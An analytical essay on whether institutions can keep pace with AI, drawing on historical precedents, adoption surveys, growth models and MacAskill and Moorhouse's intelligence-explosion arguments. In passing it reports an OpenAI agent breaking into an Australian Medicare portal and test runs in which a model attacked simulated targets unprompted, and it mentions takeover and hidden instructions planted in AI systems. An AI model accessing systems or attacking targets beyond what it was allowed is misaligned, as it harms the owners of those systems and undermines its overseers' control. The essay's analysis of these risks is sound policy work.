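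Handing out money quickly is easier than making powerful companies stop doing something profitable, which many proposals for AI require. But in the same weeks governments also closed shops and factories and ordered people to stay at home. They could do this within days because most already had public-health laws that allowed it, and because hospitals were filling up and people could follow the daily death count. Governments often lack such legal powers over AI, and they may also lack such clear signs of harm, because experts such as those in Toner and colleagues' workshop read the same evidence differently.

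### The year-2000 repairs

Organisations preparing their computers for the year 2000 had the advantage of a fixed deadline. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900 and get date calculations wrong. Programmers had warned of this since the 1970s, but most organisations began serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. They spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide, by common estimates, and very little failed when 2000 arrived.

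The Y2K deadline helped because nobody could move it. Managers who doubted the warnings could not ask for another year, whereas European companies that found the AI Act's deadline hard to meet got 16 more months. The fault was also well understood, and organisations could test their repairs by setting a computer's clock forward. AI developers have no agreed date by which safeguards must work, and no comparable way to test how a much more capable future system will behave.

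The case has two weaknesses as a success story. The response took more than 20 years from the first warnings, so a fixed deadline made people finish on time but did not make them start early. It is also hard to tell how much disaster the repairs prevented, because some countries that had done much less to prepare also had few failures. Those countries may have benefited from software that companies elsewhere had repaired, or depended less on computers, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. The case is therefore good evidence that many organisations can meet a fixed deadline at the same time, but weaker evidence that their work averted a catastrophe.

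### Late notice

People knew about the pandemic and the year-2000 fault before they had to act, but a government may not learn of an incident involving AI until months after it happens. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, gained access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

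Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the remaining dates, based on documents that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The responsible agency found the company's email on 11 September and confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. The public learned of it on 24 September, the date of Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

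The public announcement came 98 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI first told the government after 84 days. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents within three days of discovering them would have brought that report forward by almost four weeks. It would not have shortened the first 55 days, when neither the company's security team nor the government had noticed the intrusion. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is 49 days, so at that pace two new leading models would have appeared before Australians heard what an older one had done.

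### Engels' pause

Even when a technology brings large gains, the people who work with it may wait a long time for their share. The economic historian Robert Allen called one such period the "Engels pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) quotes Allen's figures for Britain. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, the average worker in 1840 would have earned about 30% more.

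*Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, an earlier version of Allen's argument, covers only the years from 1800 to 1840, when output per worker rose by 37%, real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), wages began to grow in line with productivity after the middle of the century. From 1840 to 1900 they grew somewhat faster than output per worker, by 123% against 90%. By 1900, output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level, and real wages were about 2.5 times theirs. The workers' descendants did share in the gains, though on these figures wages had still not quite caught up with output per worker after 120 years.

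Allen explains the pause with a model in which property owners do the saving. New machines made investment more profitable, and owners used part of the extra income to build more machines. Wages rose substantially only after capital had built up. On this account, the pause had mainly economic causes, and faster legislation would not necessarily have ended it, though laws on factory hours, unions and voting affected how people lived through it. The wage figures are also disputed. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, estimates that real wages grew faster during the period than Allen does, which would make the pause shorter or shallower.

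If Allen is right, the pause lasted longer than most people's working lives. Someone who started work in 1800 would have been old or dead before wages began to rise quickly, and would have had little reason to call the Industrial Revolution a successful adjustment, even if historians judging it by its later results might. Faster technology could shorten such a pause if owners also build up capital faster and competition for workers then raises wages. It could also lengthen the pause or make it permanent, because AI may do the work that people would otherwise be needed to do with the new capital. The British case is a warning against assuming that general gains reach most people within a few years.

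### Nuclear weapons

Governments had to make the most serious decisions about nuclear weapons before they built institutions to deal with them. Scientists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that the uranium nucleus can split. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build a bomb and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. At that point no treaty limited nuclear weapons and no American statute dealt with them. A few officials and scientists, working in secret, had advised the president on the use of the bombs.

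Congress created a civilian commission to run the American nuclear programme a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. International institutions took much longer. An American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed in the United Nations, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. By then almost 25 years had passed since the bombings, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers together had tens of thousands of warheads.

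Governments often learned from crises, as the communications link between Washington and Moscow shows. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two capitals took hours to send, translate and deliver. The leaders set up the link eight months later because they had seen how dangerous the delay was. They could learn this way because the crisis ended peacefully and they had time to act before the next one.

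Slow learning was also less dangerous because nuclear bombs were hard to make. A country needed large industrial plants to produce enriched uranium or plutonium, so for decades only a few governments could build nuclear weapons, and others could often see them trying. Training a frontier AI model also takes large, visible facilities. But a finished model is a set of computer files, and anyone who steals or downloads them can copy them at almost no cost. Governments that waited 25 years to control the spread of such models would probably be too late.

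### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened within ten years. The Second World War would last about seven months. Thirty former colonies would become independent states within a year. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

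MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that if people also thought and acted ten times as fast, history would run the same course at a higher speed. The problem arises when technology speeds up and people don't. To show this, they offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would face the same inventions with a tenth of the time to understand them, discuss them and agree on rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people would make more serious mistakes in such a world, but not that it would be worse overall, since the benefits would also come faster.

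The missile crisis fits the second version less neatly than the first. In 1962 the pace depended on ships crossing the Atlantic and on two governments trying to work out each other's intentions, and faster science would not have sped up either tenfold. Some crises would last as long as before, and the main change would be that they happened more often. But there is evidence that shortening a crisis could change its outcome. Kennedy and his advisers, most of whom favoured an air strike at first, deliberated for six days before he announced a naval blockade. A tenth of that time is about 14 hours. His brother Robert, who took part, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

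The same conversion can be applied to institutions whose schedules stay fixed. If technology moves ten times as fast, as much progress would happen during the FDA's 15 days of notice as used to happen in 150 days. The eleven months of vaccine development would be equivalent to about nine years. The 40 months between the AI Act's entry into force and its main high-risk duties would be equivalent to 33 years, about as long as from the Wright brothers' first flight to the first flight of the Spitfire. Of the responses in this section, only the emergency economic laws would still look quick, since their 16 days would be equivalent to a little over five months.

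MacAskill and Moorhouse think a tenfold acceleration is likely once AI can replace human researchers. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. AI research effort therefore grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. At that rate, AI effort would far exceed human effort within a couple of years of matching it. They accept that fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. Daily life could change more slowly still, just as factories took decades to use electricity well. The tenfold figure is best treated as an illustration, since even a twofold acceleration would make the AI Act's 40 months equivalent to almost seven years.

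### Survival as evidence

Humanity has survived every new technology so far, even when institutions responded slowly. Societies eventually made factories safer, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This record shows that slow institutions do not automatically lead to disaster, and people who predicted disaster have often been wrong. But the record is less reassuring than it seems, partly because it is short and partly because only survivors can examine it.

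There was no nuclear war in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. Assuming for simplicity that the risk was the same each year, a 1% yearly risk would have given about a 44% chance of this, so the record is unsurprising at that level of risk. Even a 3.6% yearly risk would have given about a 5% chance, so by the usual statistical standard the record excludes only risks higher than that. A yearly risk of 1% would make a nuclear war more likely than not within the next 81 years.

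Survivorship bias makes it hard to judge the risk of disasters that would leave nobody to look back. If 100 civilisations each invent a dangerous technology, 99 might survive if the danger is slight, but only ten if it is great. Every survivor sees an unbroken record of success in both cases, so they cannot tell from the record alone how lucky they were. Some philosophers reply that survival is itself evidence that the danger is slight, because more civilisations survive when it is. By this reasoning, a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. Others answer that people should learn nothing from their own survival, because they could never have observed the alternative. This dispute is unresolved, so it would be unwise to base a policy on either side.

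The bias is much weaker for smaller disasters, because people survive to record them. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the absence of one since 1945 is real evidence, if limited. Close calls also provide evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated history has more than one nuclear close call a year, which corresponds to more than one a decade in reality, or at least eight since 1945. If none of eight close calls led to war, the same statistical standard rules out only an average chance of war above about 31% per close call. This suggests that safeguards and individual judgement usually worked, but not that they were reliable. The risk also depends on how often close calls happen. If each has a 10% chance of ending in war, one a decade gives a yearly risk of about 1%, and one a year gives 10%.

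In most of the other examples, harm accumulated slowly. American factories injured workers for about 40 years before the states passed compensation laws, and British wages lagged behind output for about 60 years. In both cases many people suffered before institutions responded, but society could still correct the problem. It is reasonable to expect the same of AI harms that build up gradually, such as unfair loan decisions. For a harm that nobody can undo, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems, the only comparable precedent is nuclear weapons. Those changed over years, while the most capable AI models now change every few weeks.

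## Will the world change as fast as the laboratory?

Most institutions have to adapt to the AI that people use, and a new capability can take years to spread from the company that developed it. If this delay lasts, a school or a hospital has longer to respond than the pace of laboratory progress suggests. But the delay gives little protection where one user or developer can do great harm.

### AI as a normal technology

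The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and because they expect societies to adopt it no faster than they adopted other powerful tools.

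*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from research to social change into stages, each with its own speed limits. The table below follows Narayanan's slides of the same title.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
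| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from how their products perform in use. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took over two decades, because developers could not put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved safe.

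A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution is often justified. The software company Epic found it accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

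Even where mistakes do little harm, people may not use a capability they already have. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 and made ChatGPT select the model automatically. The example supports their point about habits, but it also shows that a single company can sometimes remove such a delay quickly.

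Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds even if AI learns to improve itself. Most of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. A better model does not make a clinical trial finish sooner or change who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement to where progress happens. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to depend on experience from real use. Isolation probably matters least in AI research, because an AI company can test new models on its own staff. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

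Slow change can still be profound. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she objects that the word "normal" hides the fact that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

### Factories and electric motors

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David (1990). Thomas Edison's first central power station began supplying electricity in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Productivity gains came nearly 40 years after the station opened.

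Early electric motors made little difference because owners installed them in factories designed for steam. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the change to between 1880 and 1930. He finds that it saved energy, but that the higher output from the same equipment and workers mattered more. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes David's explanation that owners waited because replacing a steam- or water-powered factory that still worked was unprofitable.

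An office can start using AI without putting up a new building, so 40 years is probably too long an estimate for AI. The need to reorganise carries over better. A law firm that drafts contracts in minutes gains little if each draft still waits a week for a partner to read it.

### How many firms use AI

Surveys show that AI has spread gradually among American businesses so far. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use it. According to the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and the share was expected to reach 22% within six months. This forecast was about right. The share stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis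 reported in August that it had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031.

The Census Bureau's figures on AI adoption are comparable only from November 2025 onwards. That month, the Bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Comparing figures from before and after the change would make adoption look faster than it was.

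The share of firms also understates how many people work with AI, because it counts a bakery with five employees the same as a large bank. When the Census researchers weighted firms by number of employees, the share rose from 18% to 32%. Many people use AI at work whether or not their employer has formally adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for work in November 2025.

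None of these figures measures how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that share has probably risen, but the difference between trying a tool and depending on it still matters.

### Weak links

Growth economists have another reason to expect slow change, even where people adopt AI eagerly. They apply Amdahl's law to the economy, arguing that the slow steps in a process limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a product, and AI can speed up the work that fills 80 of them. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the company needs 28 days, so it develops products about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does it a thousand times as fast, the company still needs just over 20 days. The company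 cannot develop products more than five times as fast as before unless someone also speeds up the work that fills the other 20 days.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a model of economic growth and call the slow tasks "weak links". The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it below 1, so every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and five equally important tasks, total output is

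1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + 1/Y₄ + 1/Y₅),

where each Y is the output of one task. If every Y starts at 5, total output is 1. If machines make four of the tasks unlimited, their terms fall to zero and total output rises to 5, the same fivefold limit as before.

This limit assumes that nobody moves to the fifth task. If workers were spread equally across the tasks and all moved to the fifth, its output would rise fivefold and total output would rise 25-fold. Extra workers help with some slow tasks, such as caring for patients, but do much less for a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

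Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past growth. They find that the machines doing a given task have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the people doing tasks by hand. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (the growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain) by 2023. Better machines therefore raised productivity mainly because firms kept giving them new tasks.

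In the model's projections, growth speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, which means the model no longer applies. Incomes explode only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and they had to rely on a ChatGPT research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each period, so the dates are less reliable than the mechanism.

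Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in a separate essay. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but still expects them to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. A critic, Bayesian Investor, also expects weak links to limit growth after 2030 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), but thinks that few of them will involve human labour, because software is already overcoming many of the limits of robot hands, and that energy is a more likely limit. If that is right, the slowest part of Jones and Tonetti's model could disappear decades earlier than in their main projection.

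### Technology and industrial explosions

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that slow experiments will hold research back much less than the weak-link argument implies. In their model, discoveries get harder to make, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, almost doubling each year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

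In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after it matches human research effort, or about ten-million-fold in total. That is a thousand times more than they need. The scenario already assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not set off a feedback loop of software improvement. But it also assumes that AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires, which they consider likely within two decades.

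The weakest part of the calculation is the allowance for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that ten times as much thinking can make up for physical delays, but they do not derive this figure from data. If research has weak links of the kind in Jones and Tonetti's model, no amount of thinking can fully replace a necessary experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so fast fields could make up for slow ones. They also expect AI to design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

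Which side is right may depend on what one wants to predict. Average income depends on food, housing, health care and many other things, so weak links matter a lot. But a new weapon may need a breakthrough in only one field. A government could therefore face dangerous new technologies long before its citizens become much richer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion to follow. It would begin once AI and dexterous robots can replace almost all skilled human labour, because factories could then build robots, power plants and more factories without waiting for workers. They suggest that output could double every few years or even every few months. At the 2.5% growth in Jones and Tonetti's main projection, doubling takes 28 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first robots. They compare the dexterity of general-purpose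 robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. They see plenty of room for growth after that, estimating that the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now.

Growth on this scale would be hard to miss, and governments could still refuse permission for a mine or a power plant. Institutions therefore have more chances to intervene in an industrial explosion than in one inside a data centre. But MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries could ignore environmental rules, grow faster and gain power over democracies that refuse permission.

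### Abrupt adoption

AI could also spread abruptly without an intelligence explosion. In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion that firms usually adopt a technology once it is useful enough to justify its cost, and that productivity in that area then rises very quickly for a fairly short time. He cites research by Fiszbein and colleagues on electrification and by Bartel on machines that use information technology. Smith also thinks that AI, at its present steady pace, will become superhuman in most fields within relatively few years, so institutions would face much the same problem with or without an explosion.

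Smith's argument is compatible with David's, because the national figures would still rise slowly if each factory changed quickly but different factories changed in different decades. With AI, changes in different workplaces may happen closer together. A new model can become good enough at several kinds of work at once, and its developer can offer it to everyone on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI does not reach people gradually, as earlier technologies did, so people have less time to get used to the idea. They still expect most people to take a long time to change how they work.

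A national adoption rate of 22% is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a particular occupation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention copywriting and translation as exceptions that have already lost many jobs. A labour ministry that waits for a sharp change in the national figures could miss the next such case.

### Where one user is enough

Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but Jones warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that they may speed up the risks. If a system fails when any one part fails, an attacker needs to damage only one. His example is a criminal who uses AI with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The criminal doesn't need to wait for safety approval, retrain staff or reorganise a factory.

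The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found signs of such ability in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version completed an attack on simulated targets that nobody had asked it to attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the Astra tests, so the results show what the model could do but don't measure how often the public version would do it. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 was real, however, and took only one agent from one company. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. But while an attack doesn't have to spread widely, a defence does, because every organisation that runs the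 faulty software has to install the repair.

Persuasion is a less clear case. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor might not count the donations, because people often give to charity willingly, but the result still makes it harder to rely on human limits as a protection. A company with a popular chatbot could make it more persuasive for all its users in a single update, and a fraudster needs only a model and a list of targets. However, persuasion requires people's attention, and opponents can respond, so one user has less power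 here than in a cyberattack.

AI could also concentrate power inside a state before most of the economy has changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A leader with loyal AI systems and armed robots would need far fewer of these people. Someone inside the company that built the systems could also seize power by hiding instructions in them. Building a robot army takes time and is hard to conceal, but replacing officials with software may be quicker and attract less notice.

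Companies can concentrate power even earlier, because they can use a new model internally before anyone else has access to it. An AI company that hands its research to AI also needs fewer employees, so there are fewer people who might object to a dangerous decision or report it to the authorities. If progress then keeps getting faster, a lead of a few months over competitors will be worth more and more. Companies can gain power in these ways even if hospitals and banks are slow to adopt AI.

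### Who gets extra time

Institutions have the most extra time if they can decide when AI enters use, or if they supervise organisations that can. They include medicines regulators, hospitals, courts, schools and the authorities that will enforce the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The leading model may change every few weeks, but a bank that replaces its loan software every few years will use very few of these models. The extra time will probably last years, but it could end suddenly once AI becomes good enough at a particular job. Labour ministries and benefit offices have less control, because employers decide when to replace or retrain workers.

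Cybersecurity agencies and the bodies that oversee AI companies, armies and intelligence services get little or no extra time. They may have to respond as soon as one group has a dangerous capability, which can be before the public knows the model exists. Election authorities and police fraud units get an amount of time somewhere in between, because persuasion and fraud need willing listeners but not widespread adoption.

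The same institution can have years to make one decision and almost no time to make another. A hospital can spend five years deciding whether to let AI diagnose its patients, but criminals can use AI to attack its computers as soon as they have a capable model.

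## What can be prepared in advance?

If slow adoption doesn't give institutions extra time, they have to do much of their work before a danger appears. They can do some of it without knowing which AI system will cause the danger, because many dangers require the same trained staff, legal powers and equipment. It is harder to say how much people should do now, because later AI systems might do the work better.

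### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse list the problems they think an intelligence explosion would bring. They call these grand challenges, meaning that how people handle them strongly affects how good life will be, now and later. Other researchers have written most about AI takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals outwit the people who are supposed to control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse spend more time on dangers that would remain even if AI systems did as they were told.

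New weapons are one such danger. AI could help people engineer germs that spread faster than natural ones and kill almost everyone they infect. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Rulers who seized power with AI could also keep it much longer than past rulers, because human supporters eventually die but a regime could keep copying AI officials with the same values. Governments might also use AI to make commitments that nobody can withdraw, such as a treaty that both sides later regret.

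Some of the challenges sound remote. Companies may build AI systems that seem to have feelings without anyone knowing whether they do. If governments gave every copy of such a system a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would win elections. The first country or company to build industry beyond Earth could turn a brief technological lead into a lasting one, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

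MacAskill and Moorhouse also list opportunities that people could miss. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. They admit that their list is incomplete and may omit most of the important technologies, because nobody has imagined them yet.

The length of the list matters because a remedy for one challenge can make another worse. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but whoever ran the project would have enormous power. Better surveillance could help a government find dissidents as well as terrorists making a biological weapon.

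### What people can leave to later AI

A simple argument holds that the only preparation worth doing now is work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. On this view, if people can't control superintelligent AI, the other challenges on this list hardly matter, because people will no longer be making the decisions. If they can control it, they can ask it to solve those challenges, and it will do so better than anyone could today.

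MacAskill and Moorhouse think some work should wait. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs by the old methods helps only until the faster methods arrive. They would also leave most work on advanced nanotechnology until later. But they think waiting would be a mistake for many of the other challenges.

Some challenges arrive before AI can help people deal with them. For example, AI may be able to distort public debate before it can help anyone deal with the distortion. A politician or the head of an AI company might also seize power using systems well short of superintelligence. More capable systems could not then restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, since AI systems could take power more easily with help from people who already have some.

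In other cases AI could give good advice in time, but people could not act on it quickly enough. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins may stay for most of it and rely on what they learned beforehand. Early decisions also set precedents. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years almost unchanged.

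Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain from breaking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever country wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

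A small model shows how the opportunity shrinks. Suppose that each country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A country with probability p of winning will then accept any guaranteed share above p², and its rival will accept any share above (1 − p)². The part left over for bargaining is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

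At even odds, each country needs 25%, which leaves 50% to bargain over. If one country has an 80% chance of winning, it needs 64% and its rival needs 4%, which leaves 32%. At 99%, only about 2% is left. On these assumptions, most of the room for agreement disappears before either country has won. The model also assumes that the winner keeps its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard. The countries would need a way to enforce the agreement that still works after one has pulled ahead.

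Even a perfectly reliable AI adviser might not be enough for some decisions. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* distinguishes questions that AI can answer well and safely from questions that people ought to answer for themselves. Voters might trust an AI system to predict a law's effects but still want to decide whether to pass it.

### The case for starting now

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for early preparation can be broken down into five claims:

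1. An intelligence explosion is likely enough to plan for.
2. It would force people to make important decisions that they could not easily reverse.
3. For some of these decisions, trustworthy AI will come too late to help.
4. People can do useful work on them today.
5. Much of this work costs little if no explosion comes.

Preparing early is worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion isn't certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke is already coming under the kitchen door.

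Doubts about whether superintelligence is close are also a reason not to rely on it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophical paper, responds to people who would accept worse climate change for now in the hope that superintelligence will repair the damage. It concludes that the reasons for thinking such AI is close are too weak to justify taking large risks to build it. If that is right, a government that leaves its hardest problems to later AI may not get the help it expects.

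People disagree more about whether AI will come too late to help. The essay *Which questions can't we punt?*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and others, advises AI strategy researchers to postpone questions about the later stages of AI development unless they have a specific reason to answer them now. Its co-authors expect AI to increase humanity's capacity for this kind of research 100-fold, perhaps in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Work done today on how to divide up distant galaxies would then add very little. They would rather find out which checks on political power will stop working once AI plays a large part in government.

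A reader of the essay calculated how much difference this should make. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it adds nothing. In the first case today's work is nearly worthless, so its expected value falls by about half. If the chance of help from AI is 90%, the value falls to about a tenth. The reader also assumed that the value of further work on a question is inversely proportional to the work already done. Researchers should then do half as much work on a question with a 50% chance of such help as on an equally important question with none, and a tenth as much at 90%. Some questions matter several times more than others, so halving a question's value often won't change which one a researcher should choose.

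One co-author agreed with the arithmetic but thought chances above 90% would often be reasonable. The reader doubted this because AI companies might not share their best tools, AI might become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy, and people need time to get used to a new idea before they act on it.

These calculations apply to research, which consists almost entirely of thinking. Another reader pointed out that other preparations, such as monitoring for dangerous germs, have unavoidable delays. AI could design a network of sensors very quickly, but people would still have to manufacture and install them. Governments can therefore often leave hard thinking until later, but they shouldn't delay construction, training or negotiation.

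A more pessimistic critic doubts that work done today will achieve much at all. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out that philosophers have made very little progress on similar problems in 300 years, so researchers are unlikely to solve them in ten. Researchers might also solve several and still miss one that proves disastrous. The essay considers four alternatives:

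- studying which research would help with all the problems at once
- pausing frontier AI development
- building AI about as capable as people and using it to solve the problems before going further
- steering superintelligence towards solving them itself.

It favours a pause but doubts one is achievable. One reader replied that if people could solve the problems, human-level AI could too. That helps only if somebody sets the AI to work on them in time. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Cotra, AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to alignment and security when it matters most, but none has committed to a specific share.

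The pessimism is reasonable about questions such as whether an AI system can suffer, but a hospital can practise working for a week without its computers before anyone answers them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim about low costs also fits practical measures like this best. Training inspectors costs little compared with the harm they might prevent, whereas a long pause in AI development could be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

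### Saving time before it is needed

Monitoring helps people notice a change sooner, if somebody has a duty to act on the results. Most of the delay in telling Australia's government about the Medicare intrusion came before OpenAI's security team recorded it, so better monitoring could have saved more time than a stricter reporting deadline.

Governments can decide faster if they agree in advance on a trigger, an observable event that sets off a stated response. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest using a trigger to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

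Their example also shows why triggers are hard to write. By November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code, but in August it had done only about a quarter of the company's research work end to end. A 50% trigger would have gone off on the first measure but not the second. A usable trigger has to specify what to measure, who will measure it and what they will do next. Somebody also needs the legal power to carry out the response, or the trigger will only start another debate.

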